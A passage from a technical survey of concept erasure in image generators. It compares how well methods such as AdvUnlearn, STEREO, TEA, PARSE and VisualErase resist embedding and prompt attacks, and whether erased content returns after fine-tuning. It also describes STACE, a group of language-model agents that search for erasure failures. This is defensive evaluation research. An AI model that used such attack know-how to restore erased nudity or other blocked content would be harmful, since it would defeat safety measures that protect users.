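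STEREO resists embedding attacks far better than AdvUnlearn. *SuMa* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn and RACE, another adversarially trained method, remain vulnerable to the embedding attack CCE, while STEREO withstands it with some loss of image quality. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, give the numbers for one example, a model made to forget garbage trucks.

| Garbage truck, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Saha and colleagues) | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | FID | CLIP score |
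|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.01% | 97.14% | 14.23 | 31.36 |
| ESD | 40.02% | 93.81% | 14.43 | 31.22 |
| RACE | 15.90% | 92.70% | 17.74 | 29.60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.03% | 91.32% | 14.98 | 30.92 |
| STEREO | 0.00% | 9.76% | 16.42 | 30.61 |

Attack success rates against AdvUnlearn and STEREO differ by two points under UnlearnDiffAtk but by more than 80 under CCE. STEREO resists CCE better, but its FID is about 1.4 points worse than AdvUnlearn's and its CLIP score about 0.3 lower. For nudity, CCE succeeded 5.43% of the time against STEREO and 67.68% against AdvUnlearn. STEREO's FID was again worse (16.71 against 15.82), but its CLIP score was better (29.87 against 28.23).

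Like other textual inversion attacks, CCE has the weakness that the attacker's pictures supply part of the concept. After RACE had erased Van Gogh's style, CCE brought it back in 95.50% of attempts, compared with 65.50% for the unedited model. Knowledge that survived the erasure can't easily explain why the rate was higher than the unedited model's.

### Three methods from 2026

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, also train only the text encoder, but without any attacks, and training takes five seconds. A language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and, for each, five harmless prompts describing a similar scene, giving 250 pairs. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell explicit from harmless prompts by the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable to the discriminator. A penalty keeps the harmless prompts' vectors close to their original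 values.

A short argument shows why this should work. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that the frozen generator draws the concept when it receives the text vectors $z$. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral of $\Pr[h(z) > t]$ over $t$ from 0 to 1, so the average risks $R$ for explicit and harmless prompts satisfy

$$R_{\text{explicit}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + \sup_t \big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{explicit}}[h(z) > t] - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{harmless}}[h(z) > t]\big|.$$

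If no discriminator can tell the two kinds of vector apart, the last term is zero and explicit prompts are as safe as harmless ones. But the bound covers only prompts like those in the training pairs, and an attacker looks for prompts that differ from them. TEA's resistance to attack is an experimental finding that doesn't follow from the theorem.

Saha and colleagues' own method, PARSE, edits the cross-attention layers, as UCE does. It ranks the words in the model's vocabulary by how similarly to the target they steer the denoising, and treats the nearest words as directions to erase and the rest as directions to keep. It removes any component that the erase directions share with the keep directions, then projects what remains out of the layers' outputs, using the same kind of projection that Mishra and colleagues applied to CLIP's image vectors. It then attacks the edited model with textual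 inversion for up to five rounds, and erases each strong new direction it finds unless that direction belongs to something the model should keep. Taken literally, the removal step would leave nothing to erase, because the directions for some 40,000 retained words would span the whole space, which has only about a thousand dimensions. The method must therefore use a reduced set of retained directions.

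In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, the team behind the text-free search TINA+ tried to change what the U-Net draws. They took pictures in Van Gogh's style and made a realistic version of each with the same content. During training the U-Net receives a noisy Van Gogh, $z_t = a_t z^{\text{old}} + b_t \epsilon$, and has to predict the noise that would lead to the realistic picture $z^{\text{new}}$ instead. Solving for that noise gives

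$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - a_t z^{\text{new}}}{b_t} = \epsilon + \frac{a_t}{b_t}\big(z^{\text{old}} - z^{\text{new}}\big).$$

Where the two pictures agree, the target is the ordinary noise, so the model has nothing to unlearn there. VisualErase trains the model toward its target both with the prompt and without one, whereas ESD sets a target only with the prompt.

Arrows in the table go from the unedited model to the erased one. TEA's results for MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D use fixed sets of adversarial prompts that assume no access to the erased model.

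| Method | Base model | Concept | Attack success, % | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA (Farashah and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity | MMA 93.2 → 1.2, Ring-A-Bell 98.1 → 0, P4D 86.4 → 2.2 | 13.96 | 31.45 → 30.72 |
| TEA | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Nudity | MMA 43.3 → 5.4, Ring-A-Bell 38.0 → 6.3, P4D 47.1 → 10.7 | 11.03 | 32.25 → 31.13 |
| PARSE (Saha and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity | CCE 84.9 → 3.4, UnlearnDiffAtk 82.2 → 5.4, Ring-A-Bell 89.9 → 2.7 | 14.23 → 14.24 | 31.36 → 31.30 |
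| PARSE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Van Gogh | CCE 65.5 → 6.0, UnlearnDiffAtk 83.0 → 0 | 14.23 → 14.30 | 31.36 → 31.35 |
| PARSE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Garbage truck | CCE 97.1 → 8.6, UnlearnDiffAtk 92.0 → 0 | 14.23 → 14.42 | 31.36 → 31.29 |
| VisualErase (Xiang and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Van Gogh | CCE 60 → 0, UnlearnDiffAtk 96 → 0, TINA+ 76 → 0 | 14.0 → 14.7 | 26.6 → 26.5 |

On these figures, models can now be made robust with little loss of image quality. PARSE and VisualErase raise FID by less than one point and lower CLIP score by about a tenth of a point or less, whereas unprotected adversarial training had raised FID by ten points. This supports the first view, because it suggests that the large quality loss in 2024 came from the methods rather than from robustness itself.

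TEA's results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 are weaker than they look. The unedited model produced nudity for only 43% of the prompts on average. TEA removed 82% of that nudity, compared with 99% on version 1.4, and reduced the CLIP score more than it did on 1.4. It still blocked more of the prompts than SAFREE and DES, the two other methods tested on 3.5, under which about a quarter of the prompts produced nudity.

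PARSE was trained against textual inversion, so its low rate under CCE shows resistance to a type of attack covered in its training. It also leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged, and Saha and colleagues didn't test it with a search that uses no text. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on Van Gogh, five attacks that search for or supply prompts succeeded against AdvUnlearn at most 2% of the time and never against STEREO. TINA+, which searches without text, recovered the style in 68% of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 46% against STEREO, compared with 76% for the unedited model. AdvUnlearn's high rate is unsurprising because it keeps the original U-Net.

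VisualErase is the strongest evidence so far that a generator can lose a style, as measured by every available test, and keep its image quality. However, the attack success rates mostly move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 attempts per attack, and zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of 7%. Van Gogh's style also seems easy to remove, since it seldom returned when Shi and colleagues added the missing features back inside the U-Net. For Taylor Swift's face, the most successful of the seven attacks still worked 8% of the time.

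The remaining damage may fall on neighbouring concepts, which COCO captions rarely mention. Farashah and colleagues used LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images, to measure how much erasing Van Gogh changed images in other artists' styles. The distance was 0.18 for TEA, 0.22 for AdvUnlearn and 0.26 for ESD, but only 0.05 for UCE, which also changed the Van Gogh images less. After TEA erased ten celebrities, a detector recognised 82.6% of the images of 100 other celebrities, down from 89.8% for the original model.

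### Unlucky starting noise

These attacks all deliberately change the input. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) changed only the random noise from which generation starts. They ran 200 prompts related to nudity once with a fixed seed (the number that determines the noise), excluded those that produced nudity, and ran the rest with 20 other seeds. Nudity appeared in 7% of the images from ESD, 25% from UCE and 55% from Forget-Me-Not, an early method that weakens the model's attention to the target.

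The overall failure rate barely depended on the number of seeds. ESD failed on 14.0% of images with one seed and 12.75% with twenty. A single seed can therefore give a fair estimate of the average, but it can't show that a particular prompt is safe. If ESD's 7% failure rate on prompts that had passed applied equally to each of them, a user who generated 20 images from one of these prompts would have a 77% chance of at least one failure. Failures probably cluster on certain prompts, so the chance is lower for most prompts and higher for a few.

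Komaei Koma and colleagues suspect that unlearning wastes most of its updates on starting noise that would never have produced the concept. They therefore draw 20 samples of starting noise, score the resulting images with a nudity detector, and update the model only on the four that score highest for nudity. They added this step to four methods, including two more fine-tuning methods, ACE and EAP, and evaluated the results with a different detector.

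| Nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Komaei Koma and colleagues) | Images in which it returned | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 70% | 17.83 | 24.71 |
| SalUn | 1% | 22.97 | 20.00 |
| ESD → with chosen noise | 7% → 2% | 18.49 → 18.32 | 22.14 → 22.30 |
| ACE → with chosen noise | 4% → 0.5% | 18.45 → 18.97 | 23.57 → 24.28 |
| EAP → with chosen noise | 25% → 10% | 16.70 → 17.75 | 23.58 → 23.41 |
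| Receler → with chosen noise | 12% → 6% | 18.66 → 17.27 | 23.72 → 24.35 |

SalUn was barely affected by the choice of seed but lost a lot of image quality. The other methods became more robust with no consistent loss of quality. ESD and Receler improved on both quality scores, ACE improved on one, and only EAP became worse on both. So some of the apparent conflict between robustness and quality came from using a limited number of updates badly, which is consistent with the first view.

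### Tests that language models write

A fixed set of prompts finds only the failures that its writers thought of. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a group of language-model agents, called STACE, to search for failures. One agent uses summaries of earlier research to propose a way to test the erased model, and another criticises the proposal. Others write the code, run it and record the results for the next round. The agents run ten rounds for each concept, with ten images per round.

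Against models from which a short run of ESD had erased ten different concepts, STACE brought the concept back in 51.1% of images on average. The best of five other automated tests was Ring-A-Bell, whose printed average is 45.9%, although its ten scores average 48.9%. The averages hide how differently the tests behave:

| Erased concept returns, % of images (Xue and colleagues) | Ring-A-Bell | STACE |
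|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 84 | 67 |
| Violence | 54 | 20 |
| Van Gogh | 56 | 90 |
| Mickey Mouse | 1 | 20 |
| Superman | 2 | 17 |

An evaluator who ran only Ring-A-Bell would have wrongly concluded that ESD had removed Superman and Mickey Mouse, but using the agents alone would have led them to underestimate the problem with violence.

STACE was less successful against stronger erasure. The share of the agents' proposals that produced at least one failure fell from 69% with 100 epochs of ESD to 39% with 500. Among the other methods, MACE had the lowest rate, at 34%. Xue and colleagues don't report image quality for these models, so we don't know how much quality was lost to stronger erasure. Detector mistakes also inflate the rate, because a proposal counts as a success if the target is detected in at least one of its ten images. If the detector wrongly detected the target in 4.7% of images,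 as HUB's did for styles, 38% of harmless proposals would count as successes.

### Why published rates disagree, and what a fair test needs

The next table lists UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates after nudity erasure in four papers. All four use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or closely related models in the same test suite.

| UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity, % | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and Harandi | Xuan and Li | Saha and colleagues |
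|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.2 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 44.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.1 | | 35.6 | 5.4 |
| SalUn | | 11.3 | 24.6 | |
| Scissorhands | | 35.9 | 11.9 | |

AdvUnlearn's attack success rate varies from 5.4% to 35.6% between papers, and SalUn and Scissorhands swap ranks. One cause is the length of the attacker's search, which Xuan and Li cap at 100 rounds and Wu and Harandi at 40. Another is the choice of prompts, since the unedited model fails on all of Wu and Harandi's prompts but on only 82% of Saha and colleagues'. If a paper omits the unedited model's rate, a low rate for an edited model may only mean that the attack was weak, as HUB's adversarial prompts were for everything except unsafe content.

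The detectors differ too. Farashah and colleagues used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6, or 0.45 for the MMA prompts. Xiang and colleagues replaced NudeNet with a vision-language model because it often flagged images that showed nothing explicit.

Quality scores are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues compute FID on 10,000 images, while Farashah and colleagues use 5,000 and don't report a value for the unedited model. Farashah and colleagues probably measure the distance from the unedited model's own images, in which case TEA's 13.96 and PARSE's 14.24 can't be compared.

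Some papers report an attack rate without an image quality score. In Xuan and Li's tests, the most robust methods for nudity were EraseDiff, with an attack rate of 5.9%, and Scissorhands, with 11.9%. Zhang and colleagues had left both out of their nudity comparison because both had FIDs over 100. A model can have a low attack rate for nudity because it can no longer draw people at all.

Saha and colleagues try to solve this with a combined score, the harmonic mean of $1 - \text{ASR}$ (the attack success rate, as a fraction) and $1/(1 + \ln(1 + \text{FID}))$. The second term is only 0.27 even for the unedited model, so it largely determines the score. A model with the original FID of 14.23 scores 0.39 if 30% of attacks succeed. A model with an FID of 22.4 that resists every attack gets the same score, though few users would consider the two equally good.

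A fair test would start from one set of prompts and starting seeds for all methods, including the unedited model. It would use several attacks, and an attacker who knows the defence would adapt them to it. Against AdvUnlearn or TEA, for example, at least one attack should bypass the text encoder, and against PARSE at least one should use no text at all. Let $d_{i,a,s}$ be 1 if the erased concept appears for prompt $i$ under attack $a$ with seed $s$, and 0 if not. The share of $n$ prompts that at least one attempt breaks is then

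$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a,s}\, d_{i,a,s}.$$

The share of prompts broken by at least one attack can be much higher than the success rate of the best single attack, since different attacks may break different prompts. It also rises with extra attempts and with attempts wrongly counted as successes, so all methods need the same attack budget, and people should check a sample of the successes.

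The testers would measure FID, CLIP score and how well neighbouring concepts survive on the same weights they attacked. They would also run each method at several strengths, because two methods with different attack success rates and FIDs may lie on the same trade-off curve and differ only in how strongly they are applied. If every method's quality fell as its $\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ approached zero, there would be a real trade-off between robustness and quality.

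Xiang and colleagues come closest to this. They used seven attacks and scored every model's image quality with the same prompts, seeds and initial noise. But they tested each method at only one strength and did not include MUNBa, TEA or PARSE.

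## Does the forgotten content return after further training?

Unlike an adversarial prompt, which changes only the input, further training changes the model's weights. It could also undo an erasure by accident, for example if a company fine-tunes a released generator on pictures of its own products without knowing that anything was erased.

The return of forgotten content is evidence that the model retained it only when the further training data leave that content out. Pictures of the content may teach it again, as they would teach any model. But portraits of George Takei cannot teach a model what Andrew Garfield looks like, so if training on them brings Garfield's face back, the information must already have been in the model.

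### Fine-tuning generators on other pictures

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased four kinds of target from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the models on pictures without the target. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained for 1,000 steps on 25 pictures each of ten other famous people. The new data are unrelated to the target only in a narrow sense, because they come from the same domain. Most runs used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights, but for the models edited with UCE they fine-tuned all the weights.

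The table shows the share of pictures that contain the target before and after this training. SDD trains the model to treat the target's name like an empty prompt. The three objects are automobiles, ships and birds.

| Target present, % (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
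| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Most of the celebrities came back for ESD, EraseDiff and Scissorhands. This is better evidence of residual knowledge than textual inversion, since nobody supplied pictures of the people who returned. Iron Man returned much less often, though that test used only five prompts. Some of the small changes in the table mean little because unlearning had failed in the first place. SalUn's model still drew the three objects in 83.1% of pictures before any fine-tuning, and UCE had barely reduced unsafe content.

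In Lu and colleagues' tests, textual inversion recovered objects erased by UCE more often than those erased by any other method, yet further training hardly brings back the celebrities UCE erased. A method can therefore be easy to get round with a new input but hard to undo by accident. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE is stable because it maps the name directly to something broader, such as "a celebrity", and confines the edit to the cross-attention layers. Training on portraits of other people would then do little to change the effect of one particular name. ESD may instead weaken something that many celebrities' names share, which training on ten new faces would be enough to repair. That would fit their finding that the more targets ESD erased at once, the more strongly those targets returned. The other six methods showed no such pattern.

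Letting ESD train the whole U-Net instead of the cross-attention layers reduced the return of erased content only slightly. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of further training on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing them back. The celebrities that UCE had erased did not return under LoRA, and returned only slightly under full fine-tuning. Erased objects also appeared in response to prompts for something else, such as an automobile in place of an airplane, but in less than 1% of the 2,000 prompts for every method.

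Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a theory. In their simplified model, a matrix $W$ predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The concept counts as unlearned when $W$ has no output in the concept's directions $\mathcal{C}$, so that $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, where $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the projection onto those directions. They argue that any overlap between $\mathcal{C}$ and the gradients from the new data makes the concept return. But with $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, the gradient in the forgotten directions works out as

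$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_{\mathcal{C}},$$

which doesn't depend on the fine-tuning pictures at all. Pictures with no overlap would push the weights just as hard, so the theory can't explain why some training data revive a concept and others don't.

The experimental result also holds elsewhere. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned erased models on ten concepts in sequence. When the erased concept was the golf ball, the ten ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. Stable Diffusion 3 generated 50 training pictures of each, and a classifier removed any that contained a golf ball. After the tenth concept, another classifier checked 100 new pictures for the erased concept.

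| Target present, % (George and colleagues) | Golf ball | Dog | Van Gogh | Brad Pitt | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98 | 100 | 98 | 68 | 95 |
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 18 → 100 | 8 → 44 | 3 → 54 | 24 → 73 |
| SalUn | 0 → 46 | | 15 → 70 | | |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 28 → 49 | | 4 → 33 | 16 → 70 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 0 → 5 | 31 → 53 | 4 → 24 | |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 22 | 0 → 13 | | 0 → 61 |

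ESD is again among the least stable methods, and UCE again keeps most erased objects from returning. Receler does too, but it lost most of its protection against nudity. Brad Pitt's return after UCE, from 4% to 24%, is hard to reconcile with the 0.4% in the previous table. George and colleagues erased fewer people and trained on twice as many pictures, and either could have contributed to the discrepancy. Their detectors may also have been less strict.

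They also report CLIP scores, which would have been misleading by themselves. For Receler and the golf ball, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.30, close to the unedited model's 0.33, but the classifier found a golf ball in only 4% of pictures. The score presumably rose because the model was drawing grass and sand bunkers again.

### Classifiers, with a retrained model as control

None of these generators has a counterpart that never saw the target. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 to make training such a counterpart feasible. The main forget set was 500 atypical airplane pictures, a tenth of the class. The researchers chose atypical pictures because a model labels a typical one correctly even if it never trained on it, which leaves accuracy no room to recover. The model retrained without the forget set labelled fewer than half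 of the atypical pictures correctly.

Unlearning with SCRUB, random labels or circuit breakers, a method that pushes the features of the forget set away from their original values, brought forget accuracy down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each model for ten more epochs on the retain set alone. Forget accuracy rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but barely changed in the retrained model. The retain set therefore doesn't contain enough information to label the forget set, so the unlearned models must have kept the rest of the information needed.

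This is a serious problem for the first view, because a classifier can match the reference's forget accuracy right after deletion and stop matching it after routine training on data the company is entitled to keep. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, and in the larger ResNet-34. It was somewhat weaker when test images replaced the retain set, so training again on the original images seems to matter.

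The control matters even more when the new data include the target. Suppose an unlearned classifier needs 40 steps on cat pictures to recognise 80% of cats. That sounds like a memory coming back, but a model retrained without cats might need only 45, since features learned from other classes help. If it needed 400, the 40 would be good evidence of residual knowledge. With $p_u(t)$ for the share of the forgotten content that the unlearned model produces or recognises after $t$ steps, and $p_r(t)$ for the retrained model's share, the informative quantity is

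$$\big[p_u(t) - p_u(0)\big] - \big[p_r(t) - p_r(0)\big].$$

*UNO* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for image generators, using 20 pictures of the forgotten class and 50 training steps. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Without the retrained model as a control, a recovery rate on either dataset could have supported either conclusion.

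A slow return doesn't establish removal either. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on a few forgotten pictures failed to restore a classifier's forget accuracy. But the forgotten class still formed a cluster in the features, and an attack that exploited this cluster restored the accuracy. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which makes slow relearning a training goal, reports that some methods with small gaps from the reference are more vulnerable to relearning.

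### Moving the weights away from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original weights $\theta_o$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ predicts fairly well how strongly a method resists relearning. SCRUB, random labels and circuit breakers barely move the weights. $\ell_1$-sparse and fine-tuning with weight decay move them further and resist relearning better.

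They also measured accuracy along the straight line between the two models,

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_o + \lambda\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Accuracy collapses partway between the weights of the original model and those of the retrained model. There is no such collapse between the original model and SCRUB's, so no barrier prevents a little further training from moving SCRUB's weights back to the original ones.

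Two of their own methods act on this directly. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg lowers the retain loss while rewarding distance from the original:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_o\|_2.$$

Both resisted relearning much better than the older methods. TAR, which was built to withstand fine-tuning in language models, added no resistance here.

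The methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. The main comparison gave every method 100 epochs, a third of the 300 used for the original training, although Siddiqui and colleagues report that their methods already beat the others after one epoch. Moving the weights far from the original model can't guarantee that the content stays forgotten. A ResNet normalises the outputs of its layers, so one can double many of its weights without changing what it computes.

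### Making relearning costly

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, prepare a generator for someone who trains it on the target itself. (They are not the Gao and colleagues who probed ResNet's features.) During unlearning, their method simulates such an attack and adjusts the weights so that the attack goes badly. Write $g_{\text{FT}}$ for the gradient of the ordinary diffusion loss on the attacker's pictures, $g_r$ for its gradient on the retain set, $\tau$ for the attacker's step size and $\zeta$ for a weight. To first order, the method minimises

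$$-\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{FT}}) + \tau\|g_{\text{FT}}\|^2 + \tau\zeta\; g_{\text{FT}}^\top g_r.$$

The first term keeps the model bad at the target. The second flattens the loss there, so each of the attacker's steps achieves less. The third pushes the two gradients more than 90 degrees apart, so a step that relearns nudity also damages related abilities, such as drawing a woman. If the forgetting loss comes from gradient ascent, the inner product in the third term is what Chen and colleagues called hardness, and meta-unlearning is meant to make it negative.

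The harmful data in the table come from a single explicit prompt, and the clean data come from harmless prompts. ESD-u-1 is ESD-u at a weak setting.

| Nudity, % of images (Gao and colleagues) | Before | Harmful data, 50 steps | Harmful data, 300 steps | Clean data, 300 steps | FID before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.34 | 23.24 | 53.52 | 14.79 | 16.01 |
| ESD-u-1 with meta-unlearning | 0.00 | 4.23 | 38.03 | 4.23 | 16.98 |
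| UCE | 16.90 | 28.17 | 57.75 | 26.76 | 17.59 |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.41 | 18.31 | 42.96 | 4.23 | 19.20 |
| RECE | 4.93 | 11.27 | 22.54 | 7.75 | 17.47 |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4.23 | 5.63 | 15.49 | 5.63 | 18.19 |

Meta-unlearning works well against further training on clean data and early in an attack, but by 300 steps on harmful data it has only delayed the return of the forgotten content. Part of its advantage comes from a lower starting point. Over those 300 steps, ESD-u-1 gained 47 points without meta-unlearning and 38 with it. FID rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points in these three cases but fell for two stronger versions of ESD.

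The damage to related abilities is also temporary. When Gao and colleagues prompted the UCE version for a woman after one harmful training step, the image had no human features. By the twelfth step, it was generating women again, though the quality was poor. An attacker could probably speed up the recovery by adding ordinary photographs of people to the training data, but the experiments didn't test this.

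### Many requests, and what an erasure gives away

Unlearning is itself further training, and a real service would do it repeatedly. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* tested classifiers on a long series of unlearning requests, each to forget 1% of the training data or one class. When the requests were to forget random data from Tiny ImageNet, forget accuracy on the last request was on average about 33.2% higher than when each method handled a single request. All five methods, including SalUn and MUNBa, got worse.

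The results for whole classes are more reliable than those for random samples, where a lower score is not necessarily better. Fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and MUNBa became steadily worse at forgetting new classes. SalUn kept forgetting new classes, but the model later recovered most of those it had forgotten between about the 35th and 60th requests, even though the later requests did not re-expose it to them.

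The proposed explanation is that successive requests push the weights along shared directions. In a linear model where forgetting outweighs preservation, each request stretches those directions by a factor of at least $1+\rho$, so $t$ requests stretch them by at least $(1+\rho)^t$. At $\rho = 0.05$, this is about 19 after 60 requests. The model stays usable only if updates move the weights less along those directions, which reduces forgetting, or move them back, which undoes earlier forgetting. The measured updates did shrink as forgetting got worse. However, the theorem proves only the stretching, and it covers gradient ascent on a squared loss, so applying it to random labels in a deep network is an analogy.

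A model's weights may also reveal what was erased. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, compared the weights of generators before and after erasure and identified the erased objects without generating any images. They recovered the exact set for 94% to 100% of the models in every image setting they tested. They succeeded every time for AdvUnlearn, STEREO and meta-unlearning, so resistance to attack did not hide the target. Comparing the two models' images worked far less well, and found 16.2% of the objects when ESD had erased five.

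This matters little when the target is nudity, because everyone expects a developer to remove it, but it could expose a private person's deletion request. The method needs the original weights, the edited weights and a list of candidate words that includes the target, so it can't be used against a developer who erases the target before the first release and never publishes the original weights.

### What would settle whether removal can last

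Any generator will learn to draw airplanes from enough pictures of them, even if it has never seen one before. Lasting removal can therefore only mean that a model relearns the forgotten content no faster, and no more completely, than a model trained without that content learns it.

The small CIFAR-10 diffusion model that Fan and colleagues retrained without airplanes would suit this test. Experimenters could train ten such models without airplanes, using different seeds, apply each unlearning method to a model trained on all the classes, and then give every model the same further training. They would start with only the retained classes, then add one airplane picture, then ten, then a hundred. They would try several learning rates at each step, because an attacker would pick the most effective one. A method would pass if its recovery curves stayed within the spread of the ten retrained models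 and images of the other classes still looked right. If every method that passed also made images of cars and birds worse, the trade-off that Siddiqui and colleagues found in classifiers would extend to generators.

A positive result at that size might not hold for Stable Diffusion, where a concept is tied to many more related ones. Testing that would require training two large generators from scratch, one with the concept and one without, as SALMUBench did for CLIP. *UNO* left ImageNet out of its relearning comparison because training the reference generator required too much compute.
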